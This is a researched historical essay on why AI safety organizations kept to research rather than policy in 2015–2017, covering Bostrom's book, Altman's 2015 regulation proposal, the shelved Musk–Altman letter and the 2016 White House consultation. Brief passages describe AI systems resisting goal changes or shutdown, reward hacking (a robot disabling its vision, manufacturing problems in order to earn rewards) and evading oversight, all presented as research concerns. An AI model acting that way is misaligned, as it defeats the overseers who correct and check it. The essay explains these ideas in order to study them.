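# Elite attention to AI risk in 2015–2017: why safety organizations did not turn to policy, and how 2023 compares

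## The question, the organizations and the terms of the comparison

Concern about AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe as grave as human extinction, is older than the present AI industry. Until 2014 it was mostly limited to a few philosophers, programmers and donors. Then, within about a year, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk raised it in the press, and Bill Gates said he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, quoted Gates in *An Astounding Year* (2015) and expressed some amazement at how fast things had changed. In 2016 the Obama White House studied AI policy.

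The organizations that had worried longest about AI risk did not use the elite attention of 2015–2017 to move into policy. They kept most of their money and staff in research, and several advised the government against broad regulation. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, many of them moved into policy. One plausible reason they did so then and not seven years earlier is that in 2015 they thought advanced AI was decades away, and by 2023 they feared it was only years away. But a good deal else also changed between the two dates.

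The puzzle is about where most of the effort went, and it remains despite a few early exceptions. Some people deny that there is anything to explain. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, opened with the question of why nobody had prepared plans for persuading the wider world. Two participants offered fair corrections. One rejected the premise and credited twenty years of groundwork for making the concern respectable. Another pointed to people who had gone into government or the press well before 2023, among them Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind a US strategic plan for AI in 2016.

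### The argument of *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, prompted much of the new attention. By superintelligence he means a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually every area. He starts from a cautious reading of expert opinion, that human-level machine intelligence has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, quotes the passage at length.

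Bostrom next treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). While human engineers supply the effort, it grows slowly. Past a crossover point, the system does most of the work on itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If the difficulty does not rise as fast, the system could go quickly from human level to far above it, and the project that gets there first might leave every rival behind and be able to impose its goals on the world.

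Bostrom relies on two theses about what those goals would be. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. In Brundage's illustration, an agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as their own survival, more resources and protection against having their goals altered. Together, these theses imply that a harmless-looking goal can be dangerous. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that runs a factory with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 assessment by a grantmaking group, adds a point that many newspaper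 critics missed: the machine understands what people want but pursues, with great competence, the flawed goal they gave it.

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests. According to the premise-by-premise reconstruction in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), he holds that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Critics mainly challenged the idea of an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a name for having many good mental tools, so no project could outpace the rest of the world by improving a single thing. The researcher Katja Grace doubted the crossover point, at which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work, because she found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly raises its rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading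 machine learning researcher, thought growing complexity might stall AI progress. Brundage, who reports all three criticisms, judges that *Superintelligence* hardly settles the matter but does show that the risk deserves study now.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on short timelines. If controlling a superintelligent machine is hard enough, work should start early even when the machine is decades away. He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but he says humans have one advantage, which the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* gives as "we get to make the first move." The work he describes is mostly research. His chapters on society offer principles, for instance that humanity should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that superintelligence should serve everyone. Brundage complains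 that Bostrom gives little idea of which technologies to slow or how to slow them. A reader convinced by the book in 2014 would have found many technical and philosophical problems to work on but few policies to propose to legislators.

### Five organizations in 2014

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had the narrowest program. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) describes an organization that had decided in 2013 to specialize in the mathematics of making a superintelligent system safe. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, released 14 technical papers and reports, and went from one full-time technical researcher at the start of the year to four by the following March. It deliberately cut its outreach. MIRI granted that there were political challenges as well, but left "interfacing with policymakers", along with coalition-building and most publicity, to its allies. (The web page on which MIRI keeps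 this review now carries a banner that reads "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence".)

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford University, was the ally with the most access to government. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) gives its annual budget as about £700,000, which paid for 12 staff, nine of them researchers. More than four fifths of the money came from industry and academic funders, who restricted what many of the researchers could work on. Toby Ord and other staff advised governments on the future of technology, and one of their reports circulated within the British government. *Managing existential risk from emerging technology* (Beckstead and Ord 2014) was a chapter in the annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser. Policy advice was therefore part of FHI's work before Musk had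 said much about AI. Beckstead, who worked at FHI at the time, also records that much of the institute's contact with policymakers could not be made public. The surviving documents will therefore understate this contact, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had the strongest political ambitions and the least money. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype. All three had other full-time jobs. Tallinn had put in £60,000 of seed money, and CSER had not yet begun its research programs. Beckstead's notes describe an organization that meant to be "powerful" both academically and politically, so that it could turn research into policy. Its founders were already consulting policymakers and planning workshops with them.

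Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that spring. It launched on May 24 with a public panel at MIT, moderated by the actor Alan Alda, with speakers on genetics, jobs and autonomous weapons as well as long-term AI (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Its November newsletter announced the winners of an essay contest and collected press articles on Musk, Hawking and Bostrom (Galef 2014). Volunteers ran FLI at the time, and it now has more than 35 full-time staff.

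Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was a funder that began as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced the new name in August 2014 in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (Karnofsky 2014), and said it was so far only a brand. Its staff were still deciding whether to fund work on AI risk. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, ranked AI risk third among the leading candidates, behind biosecurity and geoengineering research, and expected to spend less on it than on either. He was inclined to defer to AI researchers, most of whom did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. Karnofsky added a dissenting note to the same post, arguing that the stakes were large enough to justify work even at a low probability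 of success. He wanted a well-resourced, full-time effort to think about preparations, but neither he nor Berger proposed lobbying.

MIRI estimated that in mid-2014 fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on aligning AI with human interests. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total spending for 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI. That is less than their combined budgets, partly because the estimate includes only FHI's work on AI. A field this small could have written to Congress, but it could hardly have run a campaign there, whatever its members believed about timelines.

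### Timelines, elite attention and the signs of a policy turn

AI timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and they are most useful when given as the probability of reaching that level by a certain date. In a survey that Bostrom and Vincent Müller published in 2014, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) meant a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys kept the name but asked about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That standard is much more demanding, so dates from the two kinds of survey can't be compared directly. Open Philanthropy noted that many respondents to the 2014 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, and said in the same document that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. These statements are consistent,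 because a person may expect a given level of AI in 2040 and still think that a 10% chance of it by 2025 calls for action. A distant expected date is therefore not enough to show that someone felt no urgency.

Elite attention is interest in AI risk among prominent technologists, scientists and senior officials, as distinct from concern among voters. One of these groups can take an interest without the others. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward and found, in preliminary results, that academics steered the debate about AI while politicians stayed fairly quiet. The United States may differ, but the finding is a reason not to treat a statement by Musk as evidence that legislators were interested.

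A policy turn is a shift of money, staff and public positions toward winning government action, including binding rules. An organization that made such a turn should have left traces, and there are four to look for.

The first sign of a turn to policy is the share of the budget spent on it. The share matters more than the amount, because in a growing field spending in every category may rise at once. The AI Impacts estimates are rough because they classify projects using grant abstracts and websites, and they leave out people who worked on near-term AI policy.

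Hiring policy staff is the next possible sign of a turn to policy, though a job title can mislead. The *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports that the Future of Humanity Institute hired Miles Brundage, the reviewer of Bostrom's book, as its Policy Research Fellow that year. The institute was a research center that produced AI strategy research, the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI. Such research may prepare the way for a turn to policy, but a person can do it for years without asking an official for anything.

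Formal requests for binding rules are the clearest sign of a turn to policy, because each has a date and an addressee. General advice to a government does not count, and neither does a set of principles that researchers sign among themselves. Some requests that meet this test predate 2023 and the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* lists a June 2020 open letter that urged the European Commission to take future AI capabilities into account in its regulation, and Tegmark's testimony on general-purpose AI at the European Parliament in March 2022.

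Lobbying, finally, means direct contact with legislators or officials to win a particular decision. It is easy to trace where the law requires disclosure, but elsewhere it may leave no record, as FHI's confidential dealings show. No single sign is enough to establish that an organization turned to policy, because a group can sign a letter demanding strict rules without moving any staff to policy work.

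### Policy windows

Whether an organization could have changed policy is a separate question from whether it tried. The standard account of when such efforts can succeed comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people in government come to see some condition as requiring action, often because of a sudden event, such as a financial collapse, or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals and compete to have them accepted. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure groups, and turnover among officials and legislators. When the three streams meet, a policy window opens. Kingdon defined such windows as "opportunities for advocates of proposals to push their best pet solutions" (quoted in *Assessing agricultural gene editing regulation in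 Latin America*).

Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that attention to a problem can shift dramatically while policy stays the same, because large changes also need policymakers who are willing and able to act. The definition also implies that advocates already have a pet solution when the window opens. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who worked at an AI company, made a similar point when he said that, had he foreseen how suddenly things would change, he would have wanted the community to have "huge asks" ready in advance. Someone must also join the streams. Kingdon calls this person or organization a policy entrepreneur, and *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* says that without one there is a high risk of losing the opportunity. Safety organizations were obvious candidates for the role.

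The theory has known weaknesses. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, calls it one of the great successes of policy scholarship but says this success rests on shaky foundations. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, worry that its metaphors allow scholars to use the same words for different things. The theory can also become circular if we infer that there was no window in 2016 because nothing passed, and then use the missing window to explain why nothing passed. Avoiding this requires separate evidence on each stream: whether officials saw a problem, whether anyone had a proposal, and whether those in power were willing to act on it.

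### Comparing two periods

The reasoning that would make timelines the cause of the policy turn is an instance of what John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called the method of difference. Take two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the effect occurs in the first case and fails to occur in the second, the respect in which they differ is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. A farmer who treats two identical plots alike, except that one gets fertilizer, may credit the fertilizer with the better crop. Applied here, the argument runs:

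1. In 2015–2017 there were elite attention, worried organizations and long timelines, and there was no policy turn.
2. In 2023 there were elite attention, worried organizations and short timelines, and there was a policy turn.
3. Therefore the change in timelines produced the turn.

The inference is valid only if the two lists are complete, and they are not. The field of 2014 had a handful of full-time researchers and less than two million dollars. By 2023 it had far more of both, and anyone could try AI systems. Some of the differences also have a common source. The release of an impressive chatbot may shorten a researcher's timelines, alarm voters and make officials receptive, all in the same month. Short timelines and policy work would then appear together even if the timelines had no influence on the work. The earlier period also shaped the later one, whereas the farmer's plots do not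 affect each other. People who entered the field on grants made in 2015 could later be hired for policy jobs, and they had years to learn from what had gone wrong.

The comparison is more reliable for ruling out explanations. Elites paid attention to AI risk in 2015–2017, but safety organizations did not turn to policy, so elite attention cannot have been sufficient by itself, though it may still have been necessary. Evidence from within each period is a better test of whether beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive drove the change. If they did, organizations should have revised their timelines before they moved into policy, and people who already expected advanced AI soon in 2015 should have been more willing than their colleagues to approach governments. They should also have cited timing when they explained their decisions at the time. On this point, what people wrote in 2015 deserves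 more weight than what they remembered in 2023, when they knew what had happened since.

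## What Musk, Altman and other prominent figures asked governments to do

Most of the famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 did not ask governments to do anything. On August 2, 2014, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, urging great care with AI and calling it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The next day he added that humanity might be only the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.)

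He went further on October 24, at an MIT symposium. He said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", so that nobody did anything very foolish. The press paid much more attention to another line from the same answer, in which he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The remark about oversight was a request for regulation of a sort, but Musk did not say what the rules should be or who should write them.

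Stephen Hawking told the BBC on December 2 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Much like Bostrom, he argued that a machine could redesign itself ever faster and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. He was answering a question about the software he used to speak, and he proposed no policy. The Bill Gates remark that MIRI quoted came from a question-and-answer session on Reddit on January 28, 2015. Gates expected machines first to take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. He expected them to become a serious concern a few decades after that, but he did not call for government action either. That same month Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research.

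In private, Musk had so far worried more about who would own advanced AI than about what the law should say. In his *Complaint* (2024), which opened his legal fight with OpenAI, Musk says he learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to buy it first. Musk told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's chief executive, should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and news of Google's purchase came out in January 2014. Musk gave this account a decade later to win a lawsuit, but it fits his emails from 2015 and 2016, which repeatedly mention Google and DeepMind.

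### Altman's proposal of March 2015

The one detailed request came from Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains startups. In a blog post in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". About a week later, in the March post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called on the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of SMI. He said he generally thought technology was over-regulated, but this was different because humanity's survival was at stake. The job would need a new agency because, in his view, the government had destroyed the technology industry's trust over the previous couple of years.

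The regulation would begin with observation. Regulators would look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to disclose how they worked.

Altman proposed that once a project passed "a certain checkpoint", it would have to take precautions against accidents. For example, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get a human to approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside reviewers. He was not very optimistic that such measures would stop anything but accidental errors, because he thought humans would always be the weak link. He did not say where the checkpoint lay or how anyone would measure it.

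His next demand, which was much harder to turn into law, was that the first SMI operate under rules forbidding it to harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect any other SMI under development but take no action against it, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system, so the demand would have been useless as a statute in 2015. He presented it partly as a reason to start the research at once.

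He also wanted governments to give a lot of research money to groups that complied, especially those working on safety. Finally, he asked for a long-term plan for living alongside SMI, perhaps by merging humans with machines, but said nobody had to settle that yet.

Altman expected the rules to work mainly by making it hard for developers who ignored them to find backers, since most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. He thought a well-funded group of very capable people was more likely to build SMI first than a lone programmer in a garage, who might not need backers. He acknowledged that regulation might slow American companies and let another country win, but he did not believe "a little bit of regulation" would cancel out their head start. VentureBeat, which covered the post on the day it appeared, noted that he set no deadline for the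 rules but plainly felt some urgency.

Altman called his proposal "not nearly specific enough" and meant it to begin a conversation. It was still far more specific than anything Musk had said in public, and a legislator could have drafted a bill from its reporting requirement alone.

Altman's remarks suggest that long timelines may have made policy work feel less urgent but did not make it unreasonable. He gave three reasons why people had discussed the danger so much and the remedies so little: many did not believe that a machine could ever match the human brain, the problem was very hard, and SMI was "probably still decades away" while other problems were already pressing. A well-informed observer thus named long timelines as a cause of inaction at the time. But Altman held the same belief about timing and asked for regulation anyway, because the work that had to come first would take so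 long. In his earlier post he had called the view that SMI was "definitely very far off" "sloppy, dangerous thinking". That is compatible with "probably still decades away", which allows for an earlier date.

At the end of the post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), an AI researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time. Reading a draft is not the same as endorsing it, and any of them may have advised against parts of the plan. But Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who headed two safety organizations, saw a plan for a new agency, capability reports and mandatory safeguards before the public did, and neither organization campaigned for it. This rules out the explanation that safety organizations did not turn to policy because the idea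 of binding rules had not reached them.

### The regulation letter

Altman also tried to recruit allies, according to an account that comes largely from court papers. In 2024 Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, the AI laboratory the two men had helped to found, and accused them of betraying its charitable purpose. In the second version of the lawsuit, filed that August and reproduced in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme*, Musk alleged that Altman approached him in early March 2015 for help with an open letter to the US government on the need to regulate AI. Musk agreed, and the two began asking his contacts in the technology industry and in AI to sign.

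In a May 25 email to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If so, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which could hire many of the top fifty or so researchers and hold the technology for the world through some sort of nonprofit. He added that the project would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

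On June 24 Altman sent a fuller plan, which now listed the letter last. He thought it best to "wait for this to get going", meaning the laboratory, and then release the letter himself with a note saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off. He also suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out, which may mean that signatures had been hard to get. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

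The court papers suggest that the letter Altman and Musk put off in June already existed, at least in draft. Both sides accept that the two men prepared a letter themselves, and Musk says they began it in March, before either of them mentioned a laboratory in the emails released so far. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, instead takes the June email to imply that the laboratory was going to write a letter. An index of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists the June exchange among the evidence that OpenAI's side introduced on April 30, 2026.

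Musk and Altman very probably never released the letter. The main evidence that they did is a single clause in Musk's August 2024 filing, where he claimed it "was published on October 28, 2015". He later amended the complaint, and OpenAI (2025) reproduced the new version in order to answer it. The new version omits that clause but leaves the rest of the paragraph about the letter nearly unchanged. OpenAI admitted that Altman and Musk had prepared a letter to the government about AI regulation, and denied everything else in the paragraph. Musk had no obvious reason to drop the claim if it was true, because he was arguing that Altman had won him over by pretending to champion safety, and a published letter would have been good evidence for that argument.

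A planned public letter asking the US government for regulation, to be signed by well-known technologists, was shelved because its drafters wanted to do other things first. It would have been the clearest sign of a policy turn in the period, and would have reached officials a year before the White House took up AI. Nothing in the surviving emails suggests that the drafters had come to think regulation was premature, or that they were willing to wait because advanced AI was far off.

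### A laboratory instead

Over the next six months Altman and Musk worked on starting OpenAI. In July 2015 Musk had dinner with Altman, Greg Brockman (until recently the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe) and Ilya Sutskever (a leading researcher at Google). According to OpenAI, they mainly discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind. By November the founders had sent job offers to their first team. Musk met the recruits, asked for a larger role, and insisted that the laboratory be independent of Y Combinator. When his co-founders proposed announcing $100 million in funding, he told them to announce $1 billion instead and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. The founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit on December 8 and announced it three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs of the board.

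OpenAI never received the $1 billion. Musk contributed about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). That was more than twenty times what AI Impacts estimates the whole AI safety field spent in 2014. A small part of Musk's contribution would have paid for a serious lobbying office in Washington.

Altman later proposed some of the safeguards he had wanted from government as internal rules for OpenAI. In March he had wanted regulators to see what companies could do and outsiders to review their code. In October he proposed a "Safety Board", with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the directors' consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.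 These rules would apply only to OpenAI, and the people building the system would do the checking.

Musk was willing to act on his fears. In an email to Altman that November, which Field summarizes, he wrote that if he truly thought AI might be the gravest danger of the near future, "then action should follow belief". He meant giving money and time to a laboratory. In April 2016, a *New York Times* reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had dismissed fears of AI as far-fetched. Musk wrote to an aide that AI was a double-edged sword, and that it was wise to be cautious and make sure no one company or person controlled it. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI," but did not mention regulation.

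Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told a jury in 2026 that Musk turned to OpenAI because government had failed to act. *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'* quotes Molo's opening statement, in which he said that Musk had lobbied governments for regulation and met President Obama, "but the government was not stepping up", so Musk felt he had to do something. Musk gave the same jury another reason. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life.

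The 2015 emails fit Musk's version better. Altman proposed the laboratory less than three months after he and Musk had started work on the letter. They had not yet sent it, so the government could not yet have turned it down. Altman's stated reasons were that nobody could stop AI and that Google should not build it first. Musk may already have appealed to the president in person and come away discouraged, but there is little evidence about that meeting.

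### The disputed meeting with Obama

In his 2024 complaint, Musk said that he met Obama in 2015, explained the dangers of AI and argued for regulation. He said he felt that Obama understood, "but regulation never came". In the later version, he said only that he "reached out to" Obama in 2015 to discuss his concerns, and the paragraph mentions neither a meeting nor a request for rules. OpenAI replied that it did not know enough to admit or deny this claim.

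Musk described his meeting with Obama again when he testified in April 2026. Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI* reports him saying that it was one-on-one and that, instead of asking for favors for his companies, he "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI, which "no one was really using" at the time. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* quotes him as saying "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," which is a weaker claim than having argued for regulation. According to Telecomlive's *Elon Musk's testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial*, Musk also testified that Obama did not think AI was yet good enough to seem scary. In 2024 Musk had recalled that Obama understood the danger, though Obama may have followed the argument without being alarmed by it.

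William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, challenged the story in cross-examination by asking whether anyone other than Musk had ever said that AI safety was the subject of the meeting, Axios reported. Savitt's question is not evidence, and the lack of a second witness is unsurprising if only two people were in the room. The trial was also a poor place to settle the matter, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides to keep the dangers of AI to humanity out of it, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

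Musk's inconsistent dates are another reason for caution. In the 2024 complaint he placed his quarrel with Page over the word "specist" in 2013, but he testified that it happened in 2015. He was also seeking more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to believe he had always put safety first.

Obama said he had talked with people like Musk, so the two probably spoke, and Musk probably raised AI. Obama's remark does not establish that they spent an hour on it in 2015, and only Musk's word supports the claim that he asked for regulation. If he did ask, he did so in private and apparently without a draft, so officials had no text to work on afterwards.

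### The governors' meeting and the rebuttals

Musk made his best-known public appeal for regulation on July 15, 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. He told the governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization, in a way that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food were not. He said governments normally set up a regulatory agency many years after bad things happen and the public protests. He argued that this would be too late for AI, so governments should be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive".

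The governors were polite and somewhat puzzled. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had made a point of cutting rules in his state, was surprised that Musk wanted to regulate before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. He also asked what policymakers could do beyond telling companies to slow down. Musk replied that government should first learn as much as possible about the technology, and that rules could follow once it understood the issues. The first item in Altman's proposal was similar, but it also required companies to show regulators their systems. Musk had the governors' attention, but he had no bill for them to take home to their legislatures.

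Zuckerberg answered eight days later in a live broadcast. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible" of them. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Newspapers covered the quarrel, but it was about whether AI was dangerous at all and hardly touched on what a regulator should do.

AI researchers raised better objections. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the danger was far off, which assumes that preparation can wait until it is near. Altman had rejected that assumption the same month. An official who heard both men could reasonably have sided with Ng, who, unlike Altman, built AI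 systems for a living.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, made a different objection after Musk's speech to the governors. He argued that a rule adopted now is pointless unless it changes something people are doing, and he wanted Musk to say which behavior he meant to change. This objection applies regardless of when advanced AI arrives. Musk had not specified a behavior in his speech, but Altman had done so in a post two years earlier, when he proposed requiring companies working toward superhuman AI to show regulators at regular intervals what their systems could do.

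## What the Obama White House asked, heard and decided in 2016

In 2016 the US government asked the public what it should do about AI. On May 3 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced a series of workshops and a new group of officials, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the federal standards agency led the group. Twenty departments and agencies belonged to it, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the Social Security Administration. Its tasks included watching for important milestones in the development of AI.

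The safety organizations had an invitation to comment that most advocates never get. OSTP listed safety and control among its topics, set a deadline and planned to publish a report, so the organizations could expect officials to read their answers. Those answers are among the best evidence of what they wanted from government at the time.

### Four workshops

OSTP held four main workshops, each with a university or a professional society. The first, in Seattle on May 24, covered law and governance. The second, in Washington on June 7, covered uses of AI for social good. The third, in Pittsburgh on June 28, covered safety and control, and the fourth, in New York on July 7, covered social and economic effects. Officials later counted five workshops because they included a session at a business summit in Palo Alto. More than 2,000 people attended.

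Speakers in Seattle mostly set long-term risk aside. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, opened the day by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI later and that people should work on jobs and privacy now. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that his view set the tone. Although she was writing for FLI, Conn argued that people would have to solve many of the near-term problems anyway to make general AI beneficial. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics officer at the AI company Lucid, told her, for example, that citizens need to know how a program reached a decision about them, and that working out how to tell them would make later systems clearer too. Four months later the White House made much the same argument.

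The Pittsburgh workshop came closest to the concerns of the safety organizations. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, spoke there shortly after he and five colleagues released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper's running example is a housecleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, and if it learns by experiment, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that because such systems were opaque, the best protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and write tests for them. The fullest account of the day is in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main report from the process, by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. According to the report, speakers kept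 returning to what AI researchers could learn from the engineers who make aircraft, bridges and power plants safe.

This framing made the loss of control over AI a respectable subject in Washington. It also made the problem look like one for engineers with research grants to solve, and left little for legislators to do.

### What the safety organizations told OSTP

OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on June 27 and accepted responses until July 22. Respondents could write up to 2,000 words on any of eleven topics, the first of which was the legal and governance implications of AI. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on September 6 in *Public Input and Next Steps*. The collected volume, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes responses from Google, the American College of Radiology,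 a truck driver worried about his job and several people who mentioned *The Terminator*.

Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI, devoted most of his response to technical research. He wanted work on how to give machines goals that capture what their operators intend, make systems pursue those goals reliably, and keep systems safe when their designers have made a mistake. One example was a machine that people can shut down and that has no incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown.

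Soares turned to policy only at the end. He expected the risks to be worse if developers were racing each other, because people who fear losing a race cut corners on safety. In the long term, he wanted policymakers to use incentives to get developers to cooperate. But citing the uncertainty among experts and the good that AI could do in the near future, he wrote that "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space". He did not rule out narrow rules, but he did not propose any. His advice is also slightly inconsistent, since incentives strong enough to stop a race between rich companies would be a large intervention.

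Bostrom answered for FHI with four research topics that he called "shovel ready", a phrase usually applied to public works that can begin as soon as the money arrives. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces them:

- Scalable oversight means getting a learning system to behave as if people were watching it closely even when they can rarely check its work.
- Interruptibility means removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
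- Research on reward hacking tries to prevent a system from taking its objective so literally that it causes damage, for instance by creating problems in order to earn rewards for solving them.
- Value learning means working out what people want from how they behave, although people are not perfectly rational.

FLI asked for research funding in both of its responses. In the first, Richard Mallah recommended that at least 5% of AI funding go toward making AI robust, interpretable, safe and aligned with human values. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so 5% of that alone would have been about $55 million, more than thirty times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2014 by AI Impacts' estimate. In the second, Anthony Aguirre asked for more funding for several research agendas, including MIRI's. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also suggested public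 funding, so that researchers could start early on systems that learn what their users value, rather than react to serious problems later.

Mallah asked for one kind of binding rule, an international agreement to keep humans in control of weapons, so FLI had no general objection to asking governments for prohibitions. DeepMind also supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons. For weapons, FLI had a specific practice to prohibit and an existing diplomatic forum in which to do it, but it had neither for general AI, and there Mallah recommended only policies to encourage developers to cooperate. Neither he nor Soares revived Sam Altman's 2015 idea that companies should have to show regulators what their systems could do.

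### What everyone else told OSTP

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, told OSTP that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that research should not suffer because of "false perceptions of threat". Although AAAI thought the safety organizations were mistaken about the danger, it asked for more law than MIRI did, perhaps partly because it was thinking about systems already in use, for which it is much easier to say what a law should require. It wanted lawyers, researchers, manufacturers and consumer advocates to draft model laws on who is to blame when an AI system makes a bad decision, and legislatures to pass reasonable statutes. It opposed blanket laws for the field, but suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings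 so that people could keep control of them.

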